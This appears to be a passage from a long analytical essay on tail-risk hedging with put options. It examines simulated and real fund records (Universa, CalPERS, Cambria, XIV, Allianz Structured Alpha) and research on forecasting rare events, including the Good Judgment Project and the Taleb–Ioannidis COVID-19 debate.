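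How often the investor tops up the hedge also affects how much she spends on it. Edesess assumed that she restored the 3.33 per cent once a year. If she had done so every quarter in a rising market, where the puts quickly lost their value, she could have spent up to 13 per cent a year.

### When to sell after a crash

A market rebound before expiry can erase a put's payout, as it would have in 2025, so the owner often has to sell early to keep the gain. AQR's *Working Your Tail Off* (2015) concluded that puts add value only for investors who can time crashes and sell their hedges very soon afterwards, and expressed doubt that investors can do either.

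Selling too early is also costly. Suppose the puts in the example would pay ten times their cost at the bottom, but the investor sells halfway down for four times. That is below the break-even multiple of 6.6, so she would have done better without the hedge, even though she bought it before a crash and sold it at a large profit.

An investor who sets a rule in advance does not have to guess when the market has reached its bottom. The simplest rule is to restore the hedge to its original share of the portfolio. If a hedge of 3.3 per cent grows tenfold while shares lose 21 per cent, roughly as in Edesess's simulation of early 2020, it becomes about 30 per cent of the portfolio. Restoring the original share then means selling nine-tenths of the hedge and buying shares after they have fallen. This protects most of the hedge's gains from a quick recovery, which would destroy them if she kept the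 whole hedge. But if the crash is only half over, the investor who rebalances has given up most of her protection and bought shares that will fall again.

New protection is expensive after a crash. Potter and colleagues found that S&P 500 puts still cost far more in the spring of 2020 than before the crash, although their prices had come down since March. Spitznagel told investors that Universa had cashed in many of its positions and kept some protection against further falls.

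Buying shares at such a moment is also hard. Berger and colleagues observe that most investors hold on for too long, sell near the bottom and return to the market too slowly, and they recommend agreeing on a plan before any crisis. They accept that a put can supply cash for buying cheap assets, but doubt that such opportunities are large and frequent enough to pay for the premiums. The purchase matters a great deal in the ten-year example because shares resume gaining 12 per cent a year straight after the crash, whereas after 1929 they kept falling for almost three years.

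### Equal risk, not equal shares

In a rising market, comparing hedged shares with unhedged shares understates the hedge's value, because the hedged portfolio carries less risk. A better comparison is with an investor who reduces risk by the same amount by owning fewer shares. In the ten-year example, an investor using only cash to limit the crash loss to 21.2 per cent would hold 56 per cent in shares and earn a compound return of 4.7 per cent a year. The portfolio with the hedge that pays ten times beats this return by one and a half percentage points a year, compared with one point against unhedged shares.

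The same benchmark sets a minimum standard for puts. If they pay about six times their cost, the hedged portfolio has the same returns, in good years and in the crash, as a mix of 75 per cent shares and 25 per cent cash. If they pay less, the mix earns as much in good years and loses less in the crash, so no investor should prefer the puts.

Roni Israelov of AQR applied this kind of test in *Pathetic Protection* (2017), using a Cboe index that buys a one-month put 5 per cent below the market every month. According to CXO Advisory's *Do Protective Equity Index Puts Work Well?*, he compared the index with mixtures of shares and cash that had the same compound return, and the mixtures generally had smaller drawdowns. He also simulated markets in which option sellers charged nothing extra for volatility. In those simulations, the puts worked well only if a fall coincided exactly with an option's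 life, and otherwise gave modest protection.

Patrick Causley of One River Asset Management came to the opposite conclusion with the same index, according to Dubach. He added enough shares to offset the puts' negative exposure to the market. Over about 40 years, the portfolio with puts earned more than the one without them, with lower volatility and a smaller maximum drawdown. This is hard to reconcile with Dew-Becker and Giglio's finding that, until about 2010, similar puts did much worse than their market exposure explained. The way Causley offset that exposure may explain part of the difference. A portfolio that moved one for one with the market could not be less volatile than the market, so his puts must still have offset some of the market's falls.

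Cash is harder to beat as a crash hedge than it looks. Dubach cites a study for the CAIA Association, a professional body for investment managers, in which several popular hedges based on volatility contracts did no better than cash. Nicolas Rabener of FactorResearch found that tail-risk funds and cash-like assets gave similar returns for their risk between 2007 and 2020.

Taleb would say that the right benchmark is whatever the investor would have done without the hedge. In his 2014 paper he wrote that without such insurance he would have stayed out of the market or added no money to it. For somebody like that, the fair comparison is between hedged shares and cash, and the hedge gets credit for most of the return on shares. A saver who would have held shares anyway gets no such benefit. Price records can't show which kind of investor somebody is, and after a long rise in prices investors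 could easily claim that they stayed in only because of the hedge.

### What a replay of the past leaves out

Edesess's record of a little over 14 years contains two great crashes, in 2008 and 2020. The probability of exactly two crashes in 15 years is 27 per cent if the chance each year is one in ten, and 19 per cent if it is one in 15. The record is therefore only 1.4 times as likely under the first frequency as under the second. Yet in the ten-year example, the hedge adds a point a year at the first frequency and falls just short at the second.

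A simulation's end date can affect its result more than the choice of strategy. Universa's letter and Edesess's article appeared within months of a crash that favored puts, and AQR's 2022 comparison appeared during a decline that favored trend following. AQR's *Chasing Your Own Tail (Risk), Revisited* (2019), published months before the 2020 crash, noted that 60/40 portfolios had earned above-average returns with unusually low risk since the financial crisis. Almost any protection looks wasteful over such a period. AQR earns fees from trend following and Universa from puts, so each had a reason to publish when it did.

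A simulation also assumes that an investor can buy at recorded prices without affecting them. This is reasonable for a small purchase of one-month puts near the market price, but doubtful for two-year puts struck 60 per cent below it. A large fund might have to pay much more than the last recorded price for those, and might struggle to sell them in a panic.

The simulated investor also never abandons the hedge. She pays the premium every January through a ten-year rise in prices, sells the puts on schedule and buys shares while others are selling. Dubach suspects that keeping a losing position may be harder than paying the trading costs, and advises anyone who would quit after three years of losses not to hedge. An investor who quits after nine years, just before the crash, has paid nine years of premiums and has no protection when prices fall.

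## The records of funds that bought or sold crash protection

The results of real crash-protection funds are a harder test of Taleb's advice than simulations because they include fees and the prices that managers actually paid. Clients can also leave a real fund, and some have left shortly before a crash, whereas a simulation assumes that the investor stays. Most of these funds are private, though, and release only some of their figures.

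### Empirica

Taleb and Mark Spitznagel founded Empirica Capital in 1999. According to a letter to investors, one of its funds, Empirica Kurtosis, gained 56.9 per cent in 2000, then lost 8.4 per cent in 2001, 13.8 per cent in 2002 and 3.9 per cent in 2003. A client who stayed for all four years gained 19 per cent, while the S&P 500 lost about 20 per cent including dividends. A client who joined after the first year had lost 24 per cent by the end of 2003.

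The fund had its worst year in 2002, which was also the worst year for shares, with a loss of 22 per cent. The fund probably did badly because the market fell in stages, with rallies in between, too slowly for short-dated options to pay off.

Taleb and Spitznagel closed Empirica in about 2005. *Nassim Taleb — and Universa — Versus the World* (Segal, 2020) attributes the closure to Taleb's health, and Taleb has said he wanted to write and do research. Other accounts attribute it to poor returns in a calm market. Empirica's clients paid for protection through the calm years but no longer had it in 2008.

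### What 3,612 per cent means

Spitznagel started Universa in January 2007 with $300 million, shortly before the financial crisis. The firm made more than 100 per cent for its clients in 2008, according to Fox Business' *A Decade After Crisis, Investors Have Stopped Hunting for Black Swans*, a reprint of a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* article. In August 2015 the S&P 500 fell 11 per cent in six trading days, and press reports put Universa's gain at about 20 per cent, or $1 billion. The firm reported returns of 3,612 per cent for March 2020 and 4,144 per cent for the first quarter of that year.

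Universa said at the time that it managed roughly $6 billion, and a 3,612 per cent return on that would have been $217 billion. Bloomberg's *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds* explains that Universa made far less because Spitznagel had calculated the return on "required invested capital", the money needed to put on the positions. The $6 billion was a different measure, since Universa defines its assets in regulatory filings as the amount of share-market risk that clients want to protect.

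The client letter gives enough information to estimate the capital behind the 3,612 per cent return. Institutional Investor's *If You Used This Hedging Strategy You'd Be Sleeping at Night* reports that a portfolio with 3.33 per cent in Universa and the rest in the S&P 500 gained 0.4 per cent in March, while the index lost 12.4 per cent. The shares therefore lost 12.0 per cent of the portfolio's value, so the hedge must have earned 12.4 per cent of it. At a return of 3,612 per cent, that gain required capital of about 0.34 per cent of the portfolio, a tenth of the recommended allocation.

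| Base for the same gain | Return in March 2020 |
|---|---|
| Capital required for the positions (0.34% of the portfolio) | 3,612% |
| The full 3.33% allocation | about 370% |
| The whole portfolio | about 12.4% |

Aaron Brown, in Bloomberg Opinion's *Those Astronomical Returns Aren't What They Seem*, also concluded that Universa had used a tenth of the allocation as its base, which he estimated was about six weeks' premium. The last row of the table shows how much richer the hedge made an investor.

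Bloomberg's *Another Tail Risk Hedge Fund Had Eye-Popping Returns in March* (2020) reports that LongTail Alpha, a smaller Californian firm, told clients that one of its funds had returned 929 per cent in the same month on the premium spent, or 157 per cent counting the cash that clients had left in reserve.

Universa's chief operating officer, Brandon Yarckin, defends the firm's method with an example. A client hedges $1 billion with $5 million of capital in January 2020 and earns 4,000 per cent in March, so the account holds $205 million. The client withdraws $200 million and then loses the remaining $5 million as the market recovers. The client has made $195 million, but the standard calculation of a fund's return, which compounds the results of successive periods, would show a loss of 100 per cent for the year.

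Yarckin is right that standard returns can mislead when clients take out their gains, but his example doesn't justify quoting only the return on a few weeks' premium. Of the eight current or former tail-risk fund managers Bloomberg interviewed, six said that return on required invested capital was not a standard measure. One reported a similar figure, but gave it alongside the return on the client's whole hedged portfolio.

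The same difficulty affects Universa's long-run figures. Segal cites an audited average return on invested capital of 105.2 per cent a year from 2008 to 2019. Compounded at that rate, $1 million would have become about $5.6 billion in 12 years. No client could have earned this, because the invested capital stayed a small fraction of each portfolio. In January 2023 Spitznagel compared a 2 per cent stake in Universa to an annuity paying 114 per cent a year, which would add about 2.3 percentage points a year to the whole portfolio. He reported roughly the same gap over 15 years, in which a portfolio with 98 per cent in the S&P 500 and 2 per cent in Universa grew by 11.8 per cent a year and the index alone by 9.6 per cent. A gap of two points is an excellent result, and it is much easier to compare with other investments than 114 per cent, or the 79 per cent that Bloomberg found in another of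 the firm's letters.

Outsiders cannot check how Universa earned these returns. *How to trade like the investor who made $1bn in a day* reports that Spitznagel said it would be "worthless" to explain the trades behind the 4,144 per cent return and would not confirm that they were out-of-the-money options.

### CalPERS

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, hedged part of its shares with Universa but stopped just before the crash of 2020. Its chief investment officer, Ted Eliopoulos, had brought in the hedge after hearing Taleb speak. CalPERS had to sell shares near the bottom in the 2008 crisis, and he wanted to avoid a repeat. A pilot began in August 2017 with Universa, LongTail Alpha and some positions that CalPERS ran itself. It was meant to protect about $5 billion of shares at first, and later about a tenth of the share portfolio.

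Ben Meng, who became CalPERS's chief investment officer in January 2019, ended the programme that October, and Universa had closed its positions by January 2020. Share prices began to collapse in late February. CalPERS missed a gain of more than $1 billion on Universa's hedge. LongTail Alpha was still winding down its part, which made a final payment of about $150 million to $175 million, according to Institutional Investor's *CalPERS' Abandoned Tail Hedge Starts a War of Words*. Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb's* puts CalPERS's profit on LongTail's hedge at several hundred million.

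Meng's main reason was cost. He said the hedges cost 3 to 5 per cent of the amount protected each year, which made no sense for shares expected to return 6 or 7 per cent. Yarckin replied that Universa's part had cost only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year between August 2017 and January 2020, while the S&P 500 rose by about 37 per cent. Neither side published the payments. Their figures may differ because Meng was describing tail hedges generally and Yarckin only Universa's.

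If the protected amount stayed at $5 billion, the hedge would have cost $130 million to $195 million by March 2020 on Yarckin's figures, and $390 million to $650 million on Meng's. Keeping it would have made money in either case, but Meng could not have known that when he ended it. A payout of $1 billion is 20 per cent of the amount protected, so a hedge that costs 5 per cent a year breaks even if such a crash comes once every four years, and one that costs 1 per cent a year breaks even if it comes once every 20 years. Whether ending the hedge was a reasonable judgement with bad luck or a plain mistake therefore depends on which cost estimate is right.

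Meng also argued that the hedge could not grow to a useful size. CalPERS had more than $370 billion and was down $67 billion at the worst point of the crash. The missed gain would have covered about 1.5 per cent of that loss. He doubted that the options market could support protection for much more than $10 billion of shares. This objection is strong for CalPERS but would not apply to a family with $50 million.

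He said that other defences, including long-term government bonds and a different mix of shares, had offset $11 billion of losses. Taleb replied that these had cost about $30 billion in the previous market rise, by what he called a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Taleb was right to insist on counting the cost in good years, but he did not publish his working. By his standard, a cautious investor also makes a loss whenever they earn less than the share market.

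Ron Lagnado, who had run the hedge at CalPERS before joining Universa, made a fuller comparison in a letter to clients, which Institutional Investor obtained. Over 12 years, a 60/40 portfolio of shares and bonds grew one percentage point a year more slowly than the S&P 500 and ended 11.3 per cent behind it. With its lead of 3.6 points a year, the portfolio with Universa ended 47.9 per cent ahead. The 60/40 portfolio was a stand-in that CalPERS did not hold. Any portfolio with 40 per cent in bonds was also likely to trail shares over a period in which shares more than doubled.

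### How many years of premiums a crash pays for

Lagnado's 12-year period began in March 2008, just before the largest payout in Universa's history. Brown estimated that a client lost about 0.22 per cent of the portfolio in a typical month. By his figures, gains from the 2008 crash covered about 20 years of premiums and gains from March 2020 covered about five, so a client throughout the period collected about 25 years' worth of premiums after paying for 12.

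A client who joined in the spring of 2009 would have paid for 11 years and collected the equivalent of five years' payments. The table repeats the calculation for March 2020 with each published estimate of the cost. The gain used is 12.8 per cent, the difference between the returns of the hedged portfolio and the index that month.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly cost | Years of premiums covered by March 2020 |
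|---|---|---|
| Universa, on the CalPERS hedge | 1–1.5% | 9 to 13 |
| Someone who heard Universa's sales pitch | 1.7% | 7.5 |
| Brown | 2.6% | 5 |
| Meng | 3–5% | 2.5 to 4 |

Universa's gains in March 2020 would cover the cost of the previous 11 years only if the lowest estimates of that cost are right. This calculation leaves out the gains from compounding and rebalancing, so a hedge that didn't quite cover its cost may still have been worthwhile. But for a client who joined after 2008, Universa's record looks much closer to break-even than its headline results suggest.

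### The other tail-risk funds

Universa is the best-known buyer of crash protection, and its results are not typical. Cboe and the data firm Eurekahedge publish an index of tail-risk hedge funds, which had only eight members in March 2020. FactorResearch's *Tail risk funds tend to be most in demand* found that the index lost 60 per cent between 2011 and the start of the pandemic. It then gained 44.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2020, according to Hedgeweek's *Long volatility and tail risk hedge funds post strongest Q1 returns*. An investor who had bought at the peak was still about 42 per cent down after one of the fastest crashes on record, because recovering from a 60 per cent loss takes a 150 per cent gain.

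The investment blogger mrzepczynski calculated in *CBOE Eurekahedge Tail Risk Hedge Fund Index* (2020) that the index lost 2.65 per cent a year from the end of 2007 to August 2020, or 29 per cent in total, over a period with two great crashes. Putting 5 per cent of a share portfolio into the index added nothing to final wealth, though it slightly reduced volatility.

Individual funds did no better in the long calm. Man Group's tail fund lost 45 per cent between its launch in 2009 and 2017. Capula's $3.7 billion fund, among the largest, made 11 per cent in 2011, lost 14 per cent in 2012, and lost money again in three of the next four years. AXA Investment Managers and the Swiss firm Unigestion closed their tail funds.

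Spitznagel's explanation was that most of his rivals were not bold enough to take the large losses in calm markets that a huge payoff later requires. March 2020 gives his claim some support. By Universa's calculation, the portfolio that gained 0.4 per cent with 3.33 per cent in Universa would have lost 11.4 per cent with the same share in the tail-risk index. The index must therefore have returned about 18 per cent that month, while Universa returned about 370 per cent on the full allocation. But a fund that keeps most of its clients' money in cash or bonds will show smaller percentages than one that asks for little more than the premiums, even if they buy the same options. The comparison shows that a dollar with Universa bought much more protection, but not that the protection was cheaper.

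### Exchange-traded funds and the slow decline of 2022

Exchange-traded funds publish a price every day, so their records are more complete. The Cambria Tail Risk ETF, which opened in April 2017, keeps most of its money in US government bonds and spends a little on puts. At the end of 2025 the puts made up 2.3 per cent of its assets. The fund had by then lost 46.2 per cent since launch, or 6.8 per cent a year, according to Cambria (2025). The yearly results in the table come from PortfoliosLab.

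| Year | Cambria Tail Risk ETF | S&P 500 with dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −12.8% | +28.7% |
| 2022 | −13.1% | −18.1% |
| 2023 | −13.3% | +26.3% |
| 2024 | −9.6% | +25.0% |
| 2025 | +5.5% | +17.9% |

An investor with 95 per cent in the index and 5 per cent in this fund, rebalanced every year, would have gained 87 per cent over the five years, compared with 96 per cent for the index alone, a difference of about one percentage point a year. In 2022, the one year when shares fell, holding the fund would have reduced the loss only from 18.1 per cent to 17.9.

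The bonds probably caused most of the fund's loss in 2022. Intermediate US government bonds fell about 15 per cent that year as interest rates rose, enough to account for the fund's whole loss. The puts may have made a small profit, but much less than an investor would hope for in a year when shares lost almost a fifth.

Other hedges disappointed too. Cboe's index of shares with monthly puts, the one Israelov tested, lost nearly 16 per cent. DeSimone, of the data firm OptionMetrics, attributes this to out-of-the-money puts, which kept getting cheaper during the year while shares declined. The tail-risk index lost 7.7 per cent in January 2022 alone, according to Opalesque, although shares fell that month. Some managers did better. The hedge fund investor Aurum reported that tail protection was the best performer among the arbitrage strategies it tracked in the year to October 2022. In a slow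 decline, results seem to depend heavily on which options a manager buys.

The Simplify Tail Risk Strategy ETF opened in September 2021 and combined puts on the S&P 500 with options that gain when the VIX jumps. Bloomberg's *Black Swan ETFs Are Facing Their Own Doomsday After a 99% Plunge* reported in 2024 that the fund was closing after losing 99.8 per cent. Two other tail-risk ETFs had closed in 2018 and 2022.

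One piece of evidence in the Cambria fund's record favours buyers. PortfoliosLab estimates that the fund typically moved 0.62 per cent in the opposite direction for every 1 per cent move in the S&P 500, and that it earned 2.7 per cent a year more than this exposure would imply. That agrees with Dew-Becker and Giglio's finding that since about 2010 puts have cost no more than an equivalent reduction in shareholdings. But the estimate covers only nine years and combines the results of the fund's puts and bonds.

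### Missing results and departing clients

The published averages are incomplete, which can bias them in either direction. If an index drops funds when they close, its later returns come only from survivors, which usually makes an investment category look better than it was. But a successful manager with enough clients has no need to report to a database, and leaving out such funds can make the category look worse. With only eight funds in the index, one missing fund could change the average considerably.

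Funds also disclose more after they do well. Institutional Investor wrote in April 2020 that Universa sent clients a letter only once a decade, and that the previous one had gone out in March 2018. Journalists had seen another by early 2023. Anonymous sources told the press about Universa's gains in August 2015 and April 2025 within weeks. Its losses in quiet months have not become public in the same way, so outsiders have a detailed record of the payouts but mostly estimates of the cost.

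A fund's return can also differ greatly from what its clients earned. Suppose a fund with $10 million doubles in a crash, attracts $90 million of new money, and then loses 30 per cent over the next few calm years. Its record shows a gain of 40 per cent, but its clients have lost $23 million of the $100 million they put in.

FactorResearch argues that demand for tail-risk funds peaks after a crash, when the options they buy have become expensive. Something like this seems to have happened after 2008. Carrier Management (2013) reported that investors were pulling out of these funds when the VIX had just fallen to its lowest level since before the crisis. Protection was unusually cheap at the time.

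Pension funds may be especially likely to leave. Karyn Williams, a former chief investment officer of Farmers Insurance, told Segal that a tail hedge appears in the accounts as a separate line that shows a loss in most years. The executive responsible has to defend it to a board and may have moved on before it pays. Yarckin says that most of Universa's clients are wealthy people and their families, who bear their own losses in a crash. Alex Dancy, whose firm Lionscrest Advisors invests only with Universa, tells clients to expect a reason to celebrate every five or seven years.

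### Funds that sold protection

Funds that sell options have the opposite record, with steady gains and an occasional disaster. Victor Niederhoffer's fund had already lost heavily on Thai bank shares when the S&P 500 fell 6.9 per cent on 27 October 1997. He could not meet his broker's demand for more cash to cover the puts he had sold, and the fund failed. The market rose 5.1 per cent the next day. His later fund, Matador, lost more than three-quarters of its value early in the credit crisis in 2007, and he closed it that September, a year before Lehman Brothers failed.

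The next famous failure was XIV, an exchange-traded note from Credit Suisse that anyone could buy. It earned the opposite of the daily return on VIX futures, which are contracts on the future level of the VIX. The note nearly tripled in value in 2017, when markets were calm. On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell 4.1 per cent and the VIX rose from 17 to 37. To restore their exposure for the next day, Credit Suisse and the managers of similar products had to buy futures that had already risen, which pushed the price up further. XIV lost 96 per cent of its value that day, and Credit Suisse closed it later that month. An investor who had bought at the start of 2017 and held on lost about nine-tenths of the original stake.

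Allianz Global Investors, part of the German insurer Allianz, ran the Structured Alpha funds, mainly for pension funds and other institutions. The managers sold options on share indices and told clients that they also bought puts as protection against a crash. The funds held about $11 billion before the pandemic. In March 2020 they lost more than $7 billion of market value, according to the US Department of Justice, and Allianz shut them down. The American business pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2022. Prosecutors said that the managers had bought cheaper puts, with strike prices much further below the market than they had promised. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that they had also altered risk reports, in one case changing a projected loss of 42 per cent to 4 per cent by deleting a digit.

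| Seller | Fall in the S&P 500 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Niederhoffer, October 1997 | 6.9% in a day | Fund wiped out |
| Niederhoffer's Matador, summer 2007 | 9% in four weeks | Lost more than 75% |
| XIV, February 2018 | 4.1% in a day | Lost 96% |
| Structured Alpha, early 2020 | 34% in five weeks | Lost more than $7 billion of about $11 billion |

Only the last of these failures involved a great crash. The other sellers failed in market falls that were minor for a shareholder without debt, because they had sold far more protection than they could pay for. Cboe's index of fully reserved put selling did not collapse in 2008. The failures therefore support Taleb's warning about selling options with borrowed money. They are weaker evidence that buyers do well, since the buyers on the other side had often paid premiums for years. They are also a biased sample, because a seller who earns 6 per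 cent a year gets little press coverage.

The journalist Martin Wolf and the economist John Kay called the sellers' pattern of frequent small gains and rare huge losses a "Taleb distribution". In one example, a trade gains $1 on most days and occasionally loses $500. If the loss comes on 0.1 per cent of days, the trade makes about 50 cents a day on average. At 0.2 per cent it roughly breaks even, and at 0.3 per cent it loses about 50 cents a day. Even at 0.3 per cent, the trade has a 47 per cent chance of getting through a year of 250 trading days without a loss.

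Taleb pointed out in a 2004 paper that selling crash protection suits a fund manager who collects a bonus every year and does not have to return it after a disaster. If a $100 million fund pays out profits of 10 per cent a year for five years and then loses everything, a manager who takes a fifth of the profits has earned $10 million, while the clients have collected $40 million and lost $100 million.

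### April 2025

The tariff panic of April 2025 was a good test for buyers of crash protection who sold it quickly. Rimmer (2025) reports in *Amid the chaos of April, this fund returned 25% to investors* that the S&P 500 was down 11 per cent at one point in the month before recovering almost completely, while the VIX rose from the low 20s to above 50. Ambrus Group's volatility fund gained 25.2 per cent that month, the most of any hedge fund that the bank Société Générale tracked.

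The Cambria fund gained 9.0 per cent on 4 April, its best day ever, lost 8.0 per cent on 9 April, its worst, and finished the month up 8.3 per cent. The True Partner fund, which trades on market swings, had gained 5.9 per cent by 11 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *True Partner Volatility Hedge Fund Gains 5.9% During April Rout* (2025).

Universa made a 100 per cent return on capital in April 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Black swan hedge fund Universa up 100% amid April volatility, says allocator*, which drew on a Reuters interview with an investor. Spitznagel would not confirm the figure. The hedge added a third of a percentage point to a client's portfolio return if the capital was again about 0.34 per cent of the portfolio, or two points if it was 2 per cent. An outsider who doesn't know the size of the stake can't say whether the month was a large success for Universa's clients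 or a minor one.

Ambrus is the most encouraging recent case for buyers, because it has avoided the usual steady losses. deBoer-Jones (2025) reports in *This Tail-Risk Fund Is Killing It in 2025 Amid Market Volatility* that the fund lost 1.7 per cent in 2022, then gained 1.7 per cent in 2023 and 13.3 per cent in 2024. Over the 24 months before its letter of April 2026, it returned 76.7 per cent before fees and 53.5 per cent after them, so fees and other charges took almost a third of the gain. The fund has existed only since 2022. It has profited from three brief jumps in volatility but has not yet faced a long calm or a crash like that of 2020.

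### November 2026

The VIX closed at 16.61 on 4 November 2026 and at 28.18 the next day. *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Went From 16.61 to 28.18* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that the index was back at 17.49 by 11 November and closed at 25.46 on 17 November.

The example put costs 5 points at an implied volatility of 28 per cent. If that volatility had risen by as much as the VIX did on 5 November, the put would have been worth about 28 points, even with no change in the index. An owner would have had to sell quickly, because nearly all of the gain would have gone by 11 November. These figures are rough, since the volatility of distant puts doesn't move in step with the VIX.

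The larger fall came later in the month, as investors worried that companies might not earn enough from their spending on artificial intelligence. On 20 November the S&P 500 dropped 3.7 per cent, according to Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). It was the index's seventh loss in a row. The S&P 500 and the Dow both closed more than 10 per cent below their records, the usual definition of a correction, and Nvidia's shares fell 14 per cent, as Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reported. The market then rebounded. The owner of a put with a strike price 20 per cent below the October peak would have received nothing unless they had sold it during the fall.

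Hedge funds in general lost more than 3 per cent in the week to 20 November, their worst week since April 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. The Cambria fund was down 11 per cent for the year as of 23 October, according to ETF Central. Some tail-risk hedge funds take almost a month to report to the databases, so their November figures may not appear until the end of the year.

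## What forecasting contests and choice experiments show about rare events

Fund records are too short to show how often crashes happen, so anyone who buys or sells crash protection relies on a judgement about a small probability. Psychologists study such judgements in two ways. In forecasting contests, people put probabilities on real events, and researchers later score the forecasts. In choice experiments, people choose between small gambles, and their choices show how much weight they give to an unlikely outcome.

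### The Good Judgment Project

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, first became known for showing how badly experts forecast. Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting* credits his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* with showing that accurate long-term political forecasting is nearly impossible. Taleb praised this research in *The Black Swan*. But *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that the experts Tetlock studied had little reason to do their best, since he had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers.

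In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started a forecasting competition between five university groups. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years. Volunteers, more than 2,000 in the first year, gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They could revise their forecasts until a question closed. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most.

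The researchers randomly chose which volunteers took about 45 minutes of training in probability, and which worked in teams or alone. In the second year, the 60 best performers, whom the project called superforecasters, formed five elite teams.

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Saying 50 per cent on every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. These are the second-year averages, grouped by when people made the forecast.

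| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people were in its last. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who says 64 per cent and is right 64 per cent of the time scores 0.46, and one who says 85 per cent and is right 85 per cent of the time scores 0.25.

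Luck cannot explain much of this, because about 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status the next year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The evidence on training is the clearest because forecasters were randomly assigned to it. The effect was modest: in *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent. It is harder to say why the superforecasters did so well, because the most talented people also had the best colleagues on their elite teams.

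IARPA's forecasting contests did not test rare events. According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), IARPA used questions whose answers its experts had rated 10 to 90 per cent likely. It also avoided questions so hard that hardly anybody could improve at them. The paper's example is whether the S&P 500 will rise or fall tomorrow.

### Why a good forecaster can be a poor investor

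Taleb thinks the problem goes beyond the choice of questions. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) separates "binary" predictions, about whether something happens, from "vanilla" exposures, where the size of the outcome matters. A forecaster can be right that a company will make a profit without knowing whether it will be one dollar or ten billion. In a passage reprinted by Hedge Fund Alpha, Taleb and Tetlock observe that a few people before 1914 foresaw a war between the great powers, but almost nobody foresaw that it would kill 20 million.

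Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, tells the story of a trader who says the market will probably go up, and whose boss is furious to find that he has bet on a fall. The trader's forecast and bet are consistent. If the market has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 1 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent, it will probably rise, but its average return is −2.3 per cent.

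Taleb also calculates how much a binary forecast leaves out. Multiplying the chance of a loss beyond K by K assumes that every such loss is exactly K. Under a power law, the true expected loss is larger by the factor α / (α − 1) given earlier. For land ownership, with α at 1.16, it is more than seven times as large. Taleb adds that the probability and the expected payoff can move in opposite directions. For example, a riskier business venture is less likely to succeed but pays more if it does.

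For share indices, though, the correction is small and fairly well known. If α is between 2.5 and 3.5, the average fall beyond K is between 1.4K and 1.67K. When a put with a strike K below the market pays out, its average payout is between 0.4K and 0.67K, a proportionally wider range. Not knowing whether the chance of such a fall is 1 or 2 per cent matters more than either, because the put is worth twice as much at 2 per cent as at 1 per cent. An investor who could get that probability from a reliable forecaster would know most of what she needed. Taleb's argument is much stronger for wars and pandemics, which the dispute turned to in 2020.

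### The exchange over COVID-19

In June 2020 the organisers of a forecasting journal's debate asked Taleb and the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis whether COVID-19 forecasting had failed. Both thought it had, for nearly opposite reasons, according to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020).

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, collected predictions that were badly wrong. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths in the state of Georgia within a month of reopening, but 896 people died. In 2009, British modellers had predicted between 3,100 and 65,000 deaths from swine flu, but there were 457. Ioannidis and his colleagues wanted better data, forecasts that gave a range of outcomes, and models that also counted the harm done by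 lockdowns.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argued that better data would not help. Taleb and Cirillo had studied 72 historical epidemics and estimated that deaths have an α below 1, which means there is no finite average to forecast. The three argued that uncertainty is a reason to act sooner, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off before take-off. They proposed treating any quantity with an α of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice. This rule is hard to apply to share prices, because estimates of α from a 40-year record could easily fall on either side of 2.5.

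Ioannidis and his co-authors objected that the 72 epidemics were only the most famous ones, chosen from the extreme end of all outbreaks. Taleb and his co-authors replied that they were studying only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that α stayed below 1 in random samples of 30 from the list. Sampling from the list cannot show what it omits, but missing small outbreaks would matter little because the estimate depends on the largest.

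Ioannidis and colleagues had a better objection, which was about cost. Taleb had compared precautions to fire insurance, and they replied that insurance makes sense only at a reasonable price. They thought a long lockdown might cost more than what it protected was worth. They also asked whether governments should prepare for an event with a 0.1 per cent chance or a 0.001 per cent chance, and at what price. Ilmanen had asked Taleb much the same question about put options. For pandemics, Taleb and his co-authors had a good answer, which was to act early, while border controls and masks were still cheap. The nearest equivalent for an investor is to buy puts before a panic, but puts cost money even in calm years.

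Ioannidis's side also misjudged a forecast. Their list of forecasts that had failed after reopening included a prediction by Ashish Jha of Harvard that American deaths would pass 200,000 in September. They noted that daily deaths had already dropped well below the rate he cited, but total deaths did pass 200,000 that month.

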